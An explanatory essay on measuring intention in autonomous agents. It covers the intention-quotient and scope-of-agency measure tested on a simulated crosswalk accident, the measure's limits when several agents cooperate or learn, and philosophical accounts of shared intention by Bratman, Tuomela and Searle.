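# Shared intentions among cooperating agents, and what a multi-agent framework for intention must model

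## Intention and how it is measured in a single agent

A shared intention is what makes several agents' actions something they do together on purpose, rather than a set of separate acts. Philosophers of action disagree about what that is. Computer scientists have a more practical reason to ask. When autonomous software causes harm, people want to know whether the harm was deliberate, negligent or accidental. Any account of shared intention depends on an account of intention in a single agent, for which there is now a measure that a computer can calculate.

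The standard illustration of the group case comes from a 1990 paper by the philosopher John Searle, which Ludwig (2007) quotes at length in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. People scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. Each intends to run there regardless of what the others have in mind. In a second scene, the people are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and they converge on one spot because the choreographer has told them to. The bodily movements are exactly the same in both scenes, but only the dancers are doing something together. Ludwig infers that the difference must lie in what the people intend, and perhaps in their other attitudes, because everything else is constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* notes, however, that some philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, understand intention through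 intentional action and not as a state of mind behind it, and they may not accept that the difference has to be an inner one.

In Searle's example, intentions are hard to infer from behaviour because the behaviour is the same in both cases. But the people might have acted differently if the rain had stopped halfway. A runner would probably slow down and go back to the grass, while a dancer would carry on. The single-agent measure also relies heavily on comparing what an agent did with what it would do in altered circumstances.

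### Intention as commitment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes an intention for the future (to finish an article by the end of the month), the intention with which someone acts (typing in order to write the introduction) and acting intentionally (typing on purpose). Much of the philosophy of intention is an attempt to explain why one word covers all three.

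Computer scientists have borrowed most from Bratman's account, which starts with intentions for the future. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people use to organise their activity over time and with each other. An intention in this sense is a commitment, and *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) identifies the features that make it one. If nothing interferes, the intention controls what the person does when the time comes. Until then, it resists reconsideration and prompts further reasoning about how to carry it out.

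Makowski's example is a trip to Japan. Someone who merely wishes to see Japan need not do anything about it, but someone who intends to go next month treats the question as settled and has to check a schedule, buy tickets and book a hotel, in a sensible order. The plan is hierarchical, with means nested under the end, and partial, since the traveller can choose the hotel later. Settling things in advance makes sense for people with limited time to think, and it lets them coordinate with others and with their own later selves. New information can lead the traveller to reconsider, but reconsidering takes effort, and each step taken brings the goal closer and makes rival plans less attractive. How firm an intention should be is disputed. Makowski thinks Bratman neglects the intentions that people drop without reconsidering them, as they often do in unstable surroundings.

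In one tradition of artificial intelligence, designers give belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents explicit records of what they believe, what they want and what they have committed to. As Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, an investigator can easily find out whether such an agent intended some harm by looking up the intention in its code. A machine-learned driver has no such record. Training gives it a rule for choosing actions, and its aims are implicit in that rule.

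Cano Córdoba and colleagues infer intention from the agent's rule for choosing actions. They use a definition from the BDI researchers Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, in which an intention is a set of states of the world that the agent has committed to reach, and measure how strongly the rule directs the agent towards those states. This approach leaves out much of the philosophical account, including subplans, the order of steps and the reasoning that fills in a partial plan. It keeps only a target and how strongly the agent pursues it. The simplification has some merit, given how badly more ambitious definitions have fared. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, which revises the measure, Cano Córdoba (2025) recalls that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multi-agent systems, call the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell".

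### Markov decision processes and policies

The measure needs a model of the agent's surroundings, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues use a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker. An MDP consists of states, actions and a transition function. A state is one way the world can be, including any information the agent could use in choosing what to do. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For instance, a car that brakes on a wet road might slow by 1 metre per second, by 2, or not at all.

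A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. In the basic version of the measure, the policy is deterministic, so the same state always produces the same action, and memoryless, so the action depends only on the present state. A trace is a sequence of states that the model allows, such as the states in the last few seconds before a collision.

In an MDP, only one agent makes choices. The transition probabilities account for the behavior of everyone else, including a pedestrian who might jump out of the way. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore leave shared intentions to a future multi-agent extension.

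### The intention-quotient and the scope of agency

Suppose a car has hit someone, and an investigator wants to know whether the policy that drove it was aiming at the collision. The investigator first marks the intended states, here all the states that count as a collision. Then, for each state s on the way there, a computer calculates three chances of eventually reaching a collision from s:

- P_π(s), the chance if the car follows its actual policy π
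- P_max(s), the highest chance that any allowed policy could achieve
- P_min(s), the lowest chance that any allowed policy could achieve

The technique for this is probabilistic model checking, which computes such probabilities exactly and doesn't estimate them from simulated runs.

With perfect knowledge and engineering, testing for intention would be simple. An agent that intends an outcome would follow a policy that maximises the chance of it, so P_π would equal P_max everywhere. Real agents can fall short of P_max even when they intend the outcome. Cano Córdoba lists some reasons: training may have ended before the policy was optimal, the agent may be trading the goal off against others, or it may have learned in a model of the world that differs slightly from the investigator's. A test that required P_π to equal P_max would therefore almost always fail to detect intention.

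The intention-quotient replaces it with a scale:

ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

The quotient is 1 if the policy is as good as possible at bringing the outcome about, and 0 if it is as good as possible at preventing it. In an invented example, a car collides with probability 0.7. The best policy for causing a collision would collide with probability 0.9, and the best policy for avoiding one would still collide with probability 0.1. The quotient is then (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75.

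The denominator has a name of its own. The scope of agency, σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s), is the gap between the best and the worst achievable chance of reaching the outcome, and it shows how much the agent's choices matter. If a car is already sliding on ice two metres from a pedestrian, the gap may be 0.02, and then a quotient of 1 is worth very little. The driver did as much as possible to cause the collision, but as much as possible was next to nothing. (The thesis shortens the name to "agency" and keeps the formula.)

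Both numbers depend on which policies count as allowed. Cano Córdoba and colleagues let the investigator exclude unrealistic ones, such as a car that stops when no other road user is near. This choice can change the result considerably. If a careful driver collides with probability 0.12 in a situation where the best realistic driver would collide with probability 0.10 and someone trying to cause a collision would succeed with probability 0.90, the careful driver's quotient is 0.025. If the allowed policies also include a car that never leaves its parking space, the lowest achievable probability drops to zero and the same driver's quotient rises to about 0.13. Adding unrealistically safe policies always raises an ordinary driver's quotient, so the two sides in a real case would have good reason to argue about which policies to allow.

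One state is rarely enough, and an investigation usually concerns a whole trace. The scope of a trace is the plain average of the scopes of its states. Its quotient is a weighted average, in which each state counts in proportion to its scope:

ρ(τ) = Σ σ(s) ρ(s) / Σ σ(s)

Since σ(s) ρ(s) equals P_π(s) − P_min(s), the expression simplifies to the sum of P_π − P_min along the trace, divided by the sum of P_max − P_min. So states where the agent could change little hardly affect the result. If the car in the invented example also passes through a state with a quotient of 1 and a scope of only 0.04, the plain average of the two quotients is 0.875, while the weighted average is about 0.76.

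To reach a verdict, the investigator sets a lower and an upper threshold for the quotient and a minimum for the scope. If the scope reaches its minimum, a quotient at or above the upper threshold counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one at or below the lower threshold counts as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Any other result is classed as "not enough evidence". Cano Córdoba compares the choice of thresholds to standards of proof in law, where a criminal conviction typically requires proof beyond reasonable doubt but a civil claim often requires only a preponderance of the evidence.

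Because a weighted average does not depend on order, an agent that pursues a goal and then abandons it can get the same score as one that starts late and persists. For Bratman, persistence is a large part of intending, so the thesis adds a definition of commitment along a trace. An agent counts as committed if, from some point on, its quotient stays above a threshold at every state where the outcome is still open, meaning neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. The idea goes back to Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who defined intention in terms of goals that an agent keeps until it believes them achieved or unattainable.

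As written, the definition is too easy to satisfy. It requires only that some such point exist, and the point may be the last state of the trace. If the trace ends in a collision, the outcome at that state is already certain, so the condition on the quotient doesn't apply, and every driver qualifies as committed to the collision. All the traces that the method examines after an accident end this way. Requiring the stretch to begin while the agent could still have changed the outcome would fix this.

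### Counterfactual scenarios

Accidents often happen when drivers have little control, so the trace that led to the harm tends to provide little evidence about intention. When the first verdict is "not enough evidence", Cano Córdoba and colleagues generate counterfactual traces, which are close to the real one but with something changed, and calculate the same numbers for them.

They describe several ways to find counterfactual traces. A human expert can ask what would have happened if the car had been slower or the pedestrian had been visible earlier, but this takes a lot of work. A computer can generate the traces instead if the states consist of separate variables and someone has marked which ones to vary. Otherwise, it can look for traces whose states all lie within a set distance of the original states. These distances can be calculated from the structure of any MDP, but doing so takes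 a lot of computation, and it is hard to explain why two states count as close.

They test the version with marked variables, which the two publications describe differently. In the 2023 paper, the variables to change are the "integral" ones, such as the car's speed. The thesis swaps the labels, using "integral" for the variables that the computer leaves unchanged. These describe the sequence of events, such as the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian. The computer instead varies "peripheral" variables, which are constant throughout the episode, such as how slippery the road is. The thesis wording fits the experiment better, since the experiment varies only the second kind.

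In a counterfactual trace of this kind, the car and the pedestrian go through the same positions as before, and the trace still ends in a collision. Only the probabilities at each point change, so the trace doesn't simulate what the car would have done on a dry road. On a dry road the brakes work, so P_min falls, and the P_π of a driver trying to avoid the pedestrian should fall with it. If P_π stays near P_max instead, the ice was not the reason for the collision.

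The computer adds counterfactual traces in batches, pools them with the original and recalculates the averages. It stops when the averages support a verdict or the number of traces reaches a limit.

### The crosswalk study

The only worked test of the method is a simulated accident. A car drives along a partly slippery street with a crosswalk, where a parked truck hides a pedestrian, and hits the pedestrian as they cross. The car's position ranges from 0 to 60 metres along the street and its speed from 0 to 5 metres per second, and at each step it can brake, accelerate or coast. Braking reduces the speed by 1 or 2 metres per second at random on a dry surface, but may have no effect on the slippery stretch. The pedestrian moves up to a metre per step, tends to use the crosswalk and usually tries not to get hit. The resulting MDP has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. The comparison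 excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

(The definition of a collision looks like a misprint. In both publications the car counts as having hit the pedestrian if they are within 5 metres of each other along the street *or* across it, which would include a car at the far end of the street that happened to be level with them. Presumably the "or" should be an "and".)

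Cano Córdoba and colleagues set the thresholds for the quotient at 0.25 and 0.75 and the minimum scope at 0.5. On the original trace, the driver's quotient was 0.73 and the scope was 0.18. The driver acted almost as dangerously as the most dangerous policy available, but that policy's chance of a collision was on average only 18 percentage points higher than the safest policy's. The scope was far too small for a verdict, and the quotient was also just below the upper threshold.

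The counterfactual traces differed in where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how recklessly the pedestrian behaved, and whether the truck was there. They came in batches of five, and the results below are averages over five runs.

| Traces, including the original | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
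| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

After 21 traces, the scope reached the required minimum, and the verdict was evidence of intentional behaviour. The analysis took a little over five minutes on an ordinary desktop processor. The quotient had passed 0.75 with the first batch and kept rising, so the extra traces were needed only to find situations in which the driver had a real choice.

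The same procedure, applied to two other drivers on the same accident, gave quite different results.

| Driver | Traces | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if an opportunity arises | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

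On the original trace, the three were almost impossible to tell apart with any confidence. A single counterfactual with a high scope was enough to separate them. The scope was highest when the road was dry, there was no truck, and the pedestrian paid no attention to cars. This is the study's best evidence that the counterfactual step is useful.

The descriptions in the left-hand column come from the thesis, where Cano Córdoba explains that the accident and the first driver were handcrafted for the experiment. The first driver was programmed to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it could, while the second was designed to be reckless and the third to be careful. The measure therefore ranked three known cases correctly, which is a reasonable check on the arithmetic but a weak test of whether the quotient tracks intention in agents that nobody wrote by hand. Cano Córdoba makes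 much the same point, calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices", and suggests validating the measure properly by asking people how intentional various agents seem to them and comparing their answers with the scores. Neither publication includes such an experiment.

The average scope rises from 0.33 at six traces to 0.64 at a hundred. Scope depends on the situation and the allowed policies, not on the driver's own policy, so the three drivers' figures can differ only because the traces did. The low value of the original trace can't account for the rise, because if the typical counterfactual had a scope of about 0.64, the average at 21 traces should already have been near 0.62. The 2023 paper describes the sampling as uniform, which should keep the expected scope of new traces level, and neither version comments on the rise. It probably doesn't affect the verdict on the first driver,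 since more traces would have raised the scope further, but it does mean that 21 traces shouldn't be taken as a guide to how many another case would need.

### Recklessness and the middle of the scale

The driver who ignores the pedestrian is the most interesting of the three. The quotient for this driver had settled at about 0.53 after a hundred traces, and more traces would be unlikely to change it.

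Cano Córdoba's thesis includes a proof that for the opposite goal, avoiding a collision, the scope stays the same and the quotient becomes one minus its old value. The cautious driver's 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian is thus 0.86 for missing them. A low quotient is therefore evidence that the driver was trying to avoid hitting anyone, which is a stronger claim than the label "non-intentional" suggests. A driver who doesn't care either way, and so has no intention to hit anybody in the ordinary sense, can get a quotient near the middle. The method's verdict is then "not enough evidence", even though a hundred traces have provided ample evidence.

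The thesis moves towards a better reading when it treats mid-range quotients as a sign of negligence or recklessness, especially in counterfactual traces. The argument is that a driver intending harm would behave differently depending on whether the pedestrian was exposed, while a reckless driver would not. That seems right for this driver, but as a general rule it conflicts with the thesis's own list of reasons why an agent with an intention may act suboptimally. For example, a driver that wanted both to hit the pedestrian and to arrive on time might compromise and also score 0.53. Telling these cases apart would require looking at how the quotient varies across situations, and averaging discards that information.

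### Models, policies and beliefs

The method depends entirely on the MDP. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that the model must be correct and include everything relevant to the case, and that in many cases no such model exists. They hope that better simulators and digital twins (detailed virtual copies of physical systems) will help. An error in the model carries over into the verdict. If the modelled brakes work better on a wet road than the real ones, P_min comes out too low, and a driver who did everything possible to stop seems to have had a choice.

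The definitions also require the agent to be expressed as a policy over the model's states. If the agent is a neural network, someone has to translate it into that form, at least for the part of the state space that matters. The definitions extend to agents with memory or some randomness in their choices, but these take more work. For an agent with finite memory, the computation for its own policy grows in proportion to the size of the memory. If the probabilities behind an agent's random choices are unknown, the investigator has to estimate them by sampling its decisions many times. Even without memory or randomness, exact model checking takes a lot of computation for large models, and the statistical version takes less but is less precise. These look like engineering problems, though they may be hard to solve for a real car on a real street.

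The missing beliefs are a different sort of problem, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call an intrinsic limitation. Someone who intends an outcome believes that their action is a good way to get it, but a policy in an MDP doesn't record the agent's beliefs. An agent that chose its actions at random could, by luck, look just as purposeful as one that acted with intent. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore claim only to find *evidence* of intentional behaviour.

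The gap matters in Cano Córdoba's example of a self-driving car whose faulty vision system reads 30 km/h speed-limit signs as 80. The car accelerates to 80 in every 30 km/h zone, so the measure would report evidence that it was speeding on purpose, but only in slow zones. Inspecting the car's internals would show that it was trying to drive at the speed limit. Cano Córdoba defends the measure's result on the grounds that, for everyone else on the road, a car that always speeds in slow zones is functionally equivalent to one that means to. This is a fairly persuasive defence of using the measure after an accident, since the fault is systematic and someone should answer for it. But as an account of intention, it gives up the distinction between a mistaken agent and a malicious one, which inquiries into intent are usually meant, in part, to establish.

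Starting from the agent's beliefs is also difficult. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in terms of what the agent believes about cause and effect, but acknowledges that these beliefs are hard to examine in real AI systems. It offers a behavioural definition as a substitute and proves that the two definitions agree for agents that adapt optimally when their circumstances change. The proof does not cover the car with the faulty camera if the car's aim is to keep to the speed limit, because the car does not adapt optimally.

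## What the single-agent measure misses when agents act together

Cano Córdoba and colleagues defend modeling only one decision-maker. They argue that, for a single agent, it makes no difference whether the other actors follow a sophisticated policy or act by chance, as long as the transition probabilities are accurate. Their crosswalk study therefore treats the pedestrian as part of the environment. Fixed probabilities govern each step the pedestrian takes, and a "hesitancy" setting adjusts them. The setting ranges from 0, for someone who never steps within reach of a car, to 1, for someone who ignores cars.

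The argument is correct if the partner's policy is fixed and known. It has problems when the partner learns, or when it plans based on what it expects the agent to do. The measure also misses some features of joint action even when every probability is right.

### Folding a partner into the environment

In a multi-agent MDP, the next state depends on the joint action, which is the combination of what all the agents do. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, use this model to study how one agent's action affects an outcome through the others. With two agents, T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the first agent does a₁ and the second does a₂. If the second agent's policy π₂ gives a fixed probability for each action in each state, an investigator can average over those actions:

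T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summing over a₂

The result is an ordinary MDP in which only the first agent chooses. P_π, P_max and P_min have the same values as they would with the partner present and its policy fixed. The partner's reasons for acting don't affect the calculation, so a partner that plans carefully and one that flips a coin give the same values if their action probabilities are the same.

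In an invented example, two robots stand beside a crate, and each must push on side A or side B at the same moment. The crate moves with probability 0.9 if they choose the same side, and otherwise stays where it is. Robot 1 pushes A, and the investigator's judgment of whether it intended the crate to move depends heavily on π₂.

| Model of Robot 2 | Chance if Robot 1 pushes A | Chance if Robot 1 pushes B | Scope of Robot 1 | Quotient of Robot 1 |
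|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pushes A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Always pushes B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Picks a side at random | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | Undefined |

Robot 1 does the same thing in every row. By the thresholds from the crosswalk study, the first row is evidence that the robot meant to move the crate. The second is evidence that it meant to keep the crate still, since a quotient of 0 for an outcome means a quotient of 1 for preventing it. In the third row, the quotient is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

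The second row can give a very unfair result. Suppose the robots had agreed on A, and Robot 2 went to the wrong side because of a fault. The accurate model of Robot 2 then has it pushing B, so Robot 1 gets the same score as a saboteur even though it kept to the agreement. The car that misread speed-limit signs had the same problem, but here Robot 1's false belief is about its partner.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues could reply that at most one row is accurate in any real case, and that the investigator should use that one. But what counts as accurate depends on what the investigator includes in the state. Suppose the robots toss a coin every morning, both see the result, and both push the corresponding side. Over a year, Robot 2 pushes A on about half the days. An investigator who has only Robot 2's records would enter a probability of 0.5 and expect the crate to move 45% of the time, but it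 moves 90% of the time.

The robots use the result of the toss to choose, so it belongs in the state. Including it gives Robot 1 a scope of 0.9 and a quotient of 1. The defence works only if the investigator already knows about the arrangement between the robots, but people investigating shared intention are usually trying to find out whether there was one.

The counterfactual step makes this worse. In the crosswalk study, the pedestrian's hesitancy was 0.5 in the original trace and ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in the counterfactual ones. Pooling such traces is reasonable for a pedestrian, because the investigator wants to know how the driver treats pedestrians in general. If an investigator did the same with Robot 2, varying its probability of pushing A evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, Robot 1's pooled quotient at the moment of choice would be 0.5 and its scope 0.36. That quotient would be close to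 that of the driver who ignored the pedestrian, even though Robot 1 may have been cooperating perfectly with its actual partner.

### Partners that learn or plan around the agent

Now suppose that Robot 2 at first pushes A only 20% of the time but gradually learns that Robot 1 always pushes A. If q is Robot 2's current probability of pushing A, Robot 1 moves the crate with probability 0.9q by pushing A and 0.9(1 − q) by pushing B. Robot 1's scope is the difference between these two probabilities, and its quotient is 0 while q is below one half and 1 once q is above it.

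When q is 0.2, Robot 1 has a scope of 0.54 and a quotient of 0, so the verdict is non-intentional behaviour. When q reaches 0.8, the scope is again 0.54, but the quotient is 1 and the verdict is intentional. When q is between about 0.22 and 0.78, the scope is below the minimum of 0.5 and there is no verdict. The drop in scope gives some warning that the quotient is about to flip, but the verdict on Robot 1 still reverses without any change in what Robot 1 does. Robot 1 may even have been pushing A from the start to teach its partner where to go.

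Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn at once from trial and reward, call this problem non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes how an agent's expected return can change when other agents update their policies, even if its own policy and the objective environment stay the same. P_π is also an expectation about what will happen, so it shifts for the same reason. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that the same action in the same observed state can then lead to different distributions of next states. The Markov property, on which an MDP depends, no longer holds. The effect is stronger when the agents know less about each other's policies.

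*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that a learning partner's behaviour changes through a structured process, not a random one that is easy to approximate. Some simple learning algorithms nevertheless treat these changes as noise, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017). In the crate example, Robot 2 moves steadily towards A, so a model that averages over the whole learning period describes it correctly at hardly any point.

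According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent that ignores the other learners and treats its surroundings as stationary can perform satisfactorily in practice, although outside some special settings it may never settle on a stable policy. A robot moving crates can therefore earn plenty of reward with a crude model of its partner. But an investigator needs accurate values of P_max and P_min to judge the robot's intention.

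If Robot 2's learning rule is fixed and the investigator knows it, the investigator can partly solve this problem by including whatever Robot 2 has learned so far in the state. The larger model is an ordinary MDP again, so the original defence applies. However, this approach requires a much bigger state space and access to the inner workings of every partner.

This repair does not help with a partner that responds to the agent's policy itself. Suppose Robot 2 reads Robot 1's program before choosing and then picks the same side. P_max and P_min compare the policies that Robot 1 could have followed, and each of those policies would have met a different response. The investigator could hold Robot 2 at A, where it actually pushed, which gives Robot 1 a scope of 0.9 and a quotient of 1. Or the investigator could let Robot 2 respond to each alternative. Then the crate moves with probability 0.9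 whichever side Robot 1 picks, so the scope is 0 and the quotient is undefined. Both calculations use accurate probabilities, and the defence gives no reason to prefer either. (If Robot 1 could also refuse to push at all, P_min would fall to 0 and the two calculations would agree, so the choice of allowed policies matters here too.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes acting on a passive world from acting on agents who try to anticipate the action. A kicked rock doesn't respond to the kicker's plans, but a person who sees the kick coming will dodge or retaliate. In another of the entry's examples, a traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a 10% risk of death from falling rocks, and the third carries a 20% risk of death from cobras. The traveller can learn these risks by watching, because neither rocks nor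 cobras change their behaviour to mislead an observer.

Then the entry turns the traveller into a fugitive and puts an armed pursuer on the far bank, who will shoot the fugitive if she is waiting at the bridge the fugitive crosses. If the pursuer always waits at the safe bridge, the fugitive's chance of survival ranges from 0 there to 0.9 at the bridge with the rocks, so the scope is 0.9. If she could predict the fugitive's choice perfectly, the chance of survival would be 0 at every bridge, and so would the scope. Real pursuers are somewhere in between, and their guesses depend on what they think the fugitive thinks. Modelling the rocks and cobras as part of the environment therefore works much better than modelling the pursuer that way.

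Cooperative partners anticipate as well, and so do bystanders. An MDP can model a pedestrian who reacts to an approaching car's speed, because the speed is part of the state. But a pedestrian who steps out because this make of car always brakes is relying on the car's policy, not just its state. If the make had a worse reputation, pedestrians would wait, and a P_max calculated with trusting pedestrians would be too high.

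Even when the investigator knows exactly how a partner would respond, a single number can mix the effect of an agent's action with the effect of the partner's response to it. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an AI system that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. The system suggests treatment C and the patient does badly. To test whether treatment E would have been better, an investigator could change the suggestion to E and recalculate the patient's chances. But the chances might improve only because suggesting E prompts the clinician to intervene.

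Triantafyllou and colleagues isolate the effect that passes through the clinician by combining two scenarios. The system's suggestions stay as they actually were, but the clinician acts as they would have if the system had suggested E. Any change in the outcome must then have come through the clinician. In simulations, including one of sepsis treatment, they found that other agents' behaviour often accounted for much of an action's effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) later split the total effect into a part that passes through other agents' actions and a part that passes through changes of state.

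The scope of agency also mixes what an agent can do with its own actions and how strongly its partner reacts to them. A gap of 0.5 between the best and the worst policy might reflect either one. This may not matter much for measuring one agent's control over an outcome, but it matters for cooperation because the partner's reactions are a large part of what needs explaining.

### Three agents when two are enough

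The single-agent measure can miss a group's influence even when the probabilities are accurate and the partners are perfectly predictable. In another invented example, three robots all push a crate that is certain to move if at least two of them push, and certain to stay put otherwise. If any one of them had stood still, the other two would still have moved the crate, so for each robot P_max and P_min are both 1 and the scope is 0. Yet the three together determine whether the crate moves, since it would have stayed put if none of them had pushed.

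If the crate crushes someone, an investigator who examines the robots one at a time therefore finds that none of them had any control over the outcome, and their individual scopes add up to zero. Any two robots together do have control, because they can still move the crate or leave it where it is even if the third pushes regardless. If one robot breaks down, each of the remaining two has a scope of 1, so adding a third robot removes the individual control that the other two had.

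The result holds even if the robots are not perfectly reliable. If each of the other two pushes with probability p, independently, the third makes a difference only when exactly one of them pushes, so its scope is 2p(1 − p). This falls from 0.5 when the others push half the time to 0.18 when they push 90% of the time and about 0.02 at 99%. With the minimum scope of 0.5 from the crosswalk study, a verdict on any member would be possible only if its teammates each pushed exactly half the time.

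Counterfactual traces can help here if the investigator picks the right ones. In a trace where one robot is missing, each of the others has a scope of 1 and, since it pushes, a quotient of 1. With enough such traces, the investigator would find evidence that each robot intended the crate to move. But these would be three separate findings, one for each robot, about situations that didn't occur. They wouldn't capture the robots' control of the outcome as a group, which would require scoring combinations of policies rather than one policy at a time.

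People sometimes apply this calculation to themselves. The encyclopedia's entry on game theory takes an example from the Battle of Delium, which Plato mentions, in a reading it describes as probably anachronistic. A soldier in the line reflects that if the defence is going to hold, it probably doesn't need him, and if it is going to fail, he will risk his life for nothing. Either way, he seems better off running. Every other soldier is in the same position, and if they all reason like this, the army loses a battle that they would all have preferred to stand and fight. Each soldier may be right that he makes little difference, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the soldiers together make little difference.

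### Agreement and coincidence

The last and most basic difficulty appears in the simplest version of the two-robot example. Suppose one pair of robots agreed by radio to push A. The robots in a second pair come from different manufacturers and never communicated, but each happens to have A as its factory setting. In the model, all four robots have the same policy of pushing A.

The measure's inputs are identical for the two pairs, so the scores are too. Each robot has a scope of 0.9 and a quotient of 1 when its partner is modelled accurately. Counterfactual traces can't distinguish the pairs either if the policies match in every state of the model. Scoring each pair as a unit wouldn't help, because the combined policies are also the same.

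Cano Córdoba's defence of the verdict on the car that misreads speed limits could apply here too, because whether the robots had an agreement hardly matters to someone whose foot is under the crate. That seems reasonable for deciding whether to compensate the injured person, but less convincing for predicting what the robots will do next. If something blocks side A tomorrow, the first pair might use the radio to settle on B, while each robot in the second pair might pick some other position without regard to its partner.

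A model that included the blockage and the radio could show this difference, because the policies would no longer match. But the investigator would have to know what to include, as with the coin toss. Likewise, a model of Searle's park in which the rain never stops can't distinguish the runners from the dancers.

The robots in the second pair have parallel intentions at most. Each may be trying to move the crate, but they aren't doing it together. Methods that look for similar aims across several agents are liable to miss this distinction. *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents* (2021), for instance, models each agent in an MDP, treats its intention as reflected in its series of actions, and uses a clustering algorithm to identify "joint intentions". Clustering is a sensible way to find agents with the same aim, but if it relies only on similar plans, it would group together everyone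 running for the shelter, whether or not a choreographer had directed them.

A multi-agent extension therefore has to represent how each agent's choice depends on what the others do or are likely to do, and what the agents can bring about jointly but not alone. Agents can meet both conditions without sharing an intention. The fugitive's best bridge depends on where the pursuer waits, and the pursuer's best bridge depends on where the fugitive crosses. Whether they meet depends on both choices, just as the crate moves only if the two robots pick the same side. But the fugitive and the pursuer are not doing anything together, and the example of the robots with matching factory settings suggests that giving them a common goal would not be enough to change that.

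## Philosophical accounts of what makes an intention shared

For about four decades, philosophers have tried to explain how acting together differs from acting side by side. Accurate mutual prediction doesn't seem to be enough. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) imagines two friends and a stranger walking down Fifth Avenue at about the same speed without colliding. Each does what suits them best given what the others are doing, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. This may also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. But only the friends are walking together. The stranger might even be looking for a way to delay one of them without touching anyone. He expects all three to get down the street without colliding, but he doesn't intend it, so he has no reason to help if one of the friends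 falls behind.

Most accounts therefore explain the difference by the participants' intentions, but they differ on what each person must intend and how those intentions must be connected.

### Intending to do one's part

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed a fairly simple set of conditions in 1988. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, a member of a group has the right sort of intention towards a joint action if she

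- intends to do her part in it,
- believes that the conditions for its success obtain, and
- believes that the members of the group mutually believe this.

Mutual belief has the same endless structure as common knowledge, but it can be false. The account's main attraction is that it uses only ordinary intentions. Each person intends her own action and need not intend anyone else's.

Searle's counterexample is a graduating class from a business school whose members have all studied Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each graduate intends to play a part in helping humanity by pursuing selfish interests. Each can also believe that this will work and that the whole class believes it will. The graduates seem to meet all three conditions, but they don't cooperate.

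An obvious fix is to require each graduate to intend a part in something that they do *together*. Searle rejected this as circular, since the account was supposed to explain acting together. Without the fix, though, doing one's "part" requires too little. If Sue's part in a walk with Jack is just to move at a certain pace, she can do her part and still trip him. The Encyclopedia mentions a possible solution, which defines the intention by the reasoning behind it. Each person asks what would be best for the group and then does a share of that. Tuomela's own later theory similarly requires reasons that all the participants share as a group.

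A formal model of the original account would need to add only a little to the single-agent measure. It would have to divide a joint action into parts, test whether each agent intends its own part, and represent what the agents believe about each other's beliefs. But it would have Searle's problem. Suppose the manufacturers of the two crate-pushing robots publish their factory settings, and each robot reads the other's. Each robot then intends to push side A, believes that the crate will move, and believes that they both believe this. The robots meet the account's conditions, but each is only relying on a fact about the other, much as the friends on Fifth Avenue rely on the stranger not to walk into them.

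### A primitive we-intention

Searle concluded that no combination of ordinary intentions produces the cooperative element. He proposed that people have a second kind of intention, which they would express as "we are doing this", and that it is primitive, meaning it can't be analyzed into simpler attitudes. Each dancer in the park runs to the shelter because of an intention of this kind about the whole performance, while each runner intends only their own running.

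The we-intention is nevertheless a state of one person's mind, and Searle did not want to posit group minds. A person can have one even if nobody else exists. In an example from the Encyclopedia, someone sees a person leaning on a stalled car and joins in, thinking "we are pushing the car". The one who joins in has a we-intention even if the other person is only stretching before a run or is a hallucination.

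This gives Searle the cooperative attitude that the business graduates lack, without circularity. But matching attitudes in separate heads may not amount to a shared intention. If one friend we-intends that they go to the beach this afternoon and the other we-intends that they work in the library, they have no shared intention. Even if they both we-intend to go to the beach, they might ignore each other's plans for getting there. Searle could reply that a we-intention is only what one person contributes, and that sharing also requires suitable we-intentions in the others. However, he didn't say how the intentions have to fit together, which seems to be most of what needs explaining.

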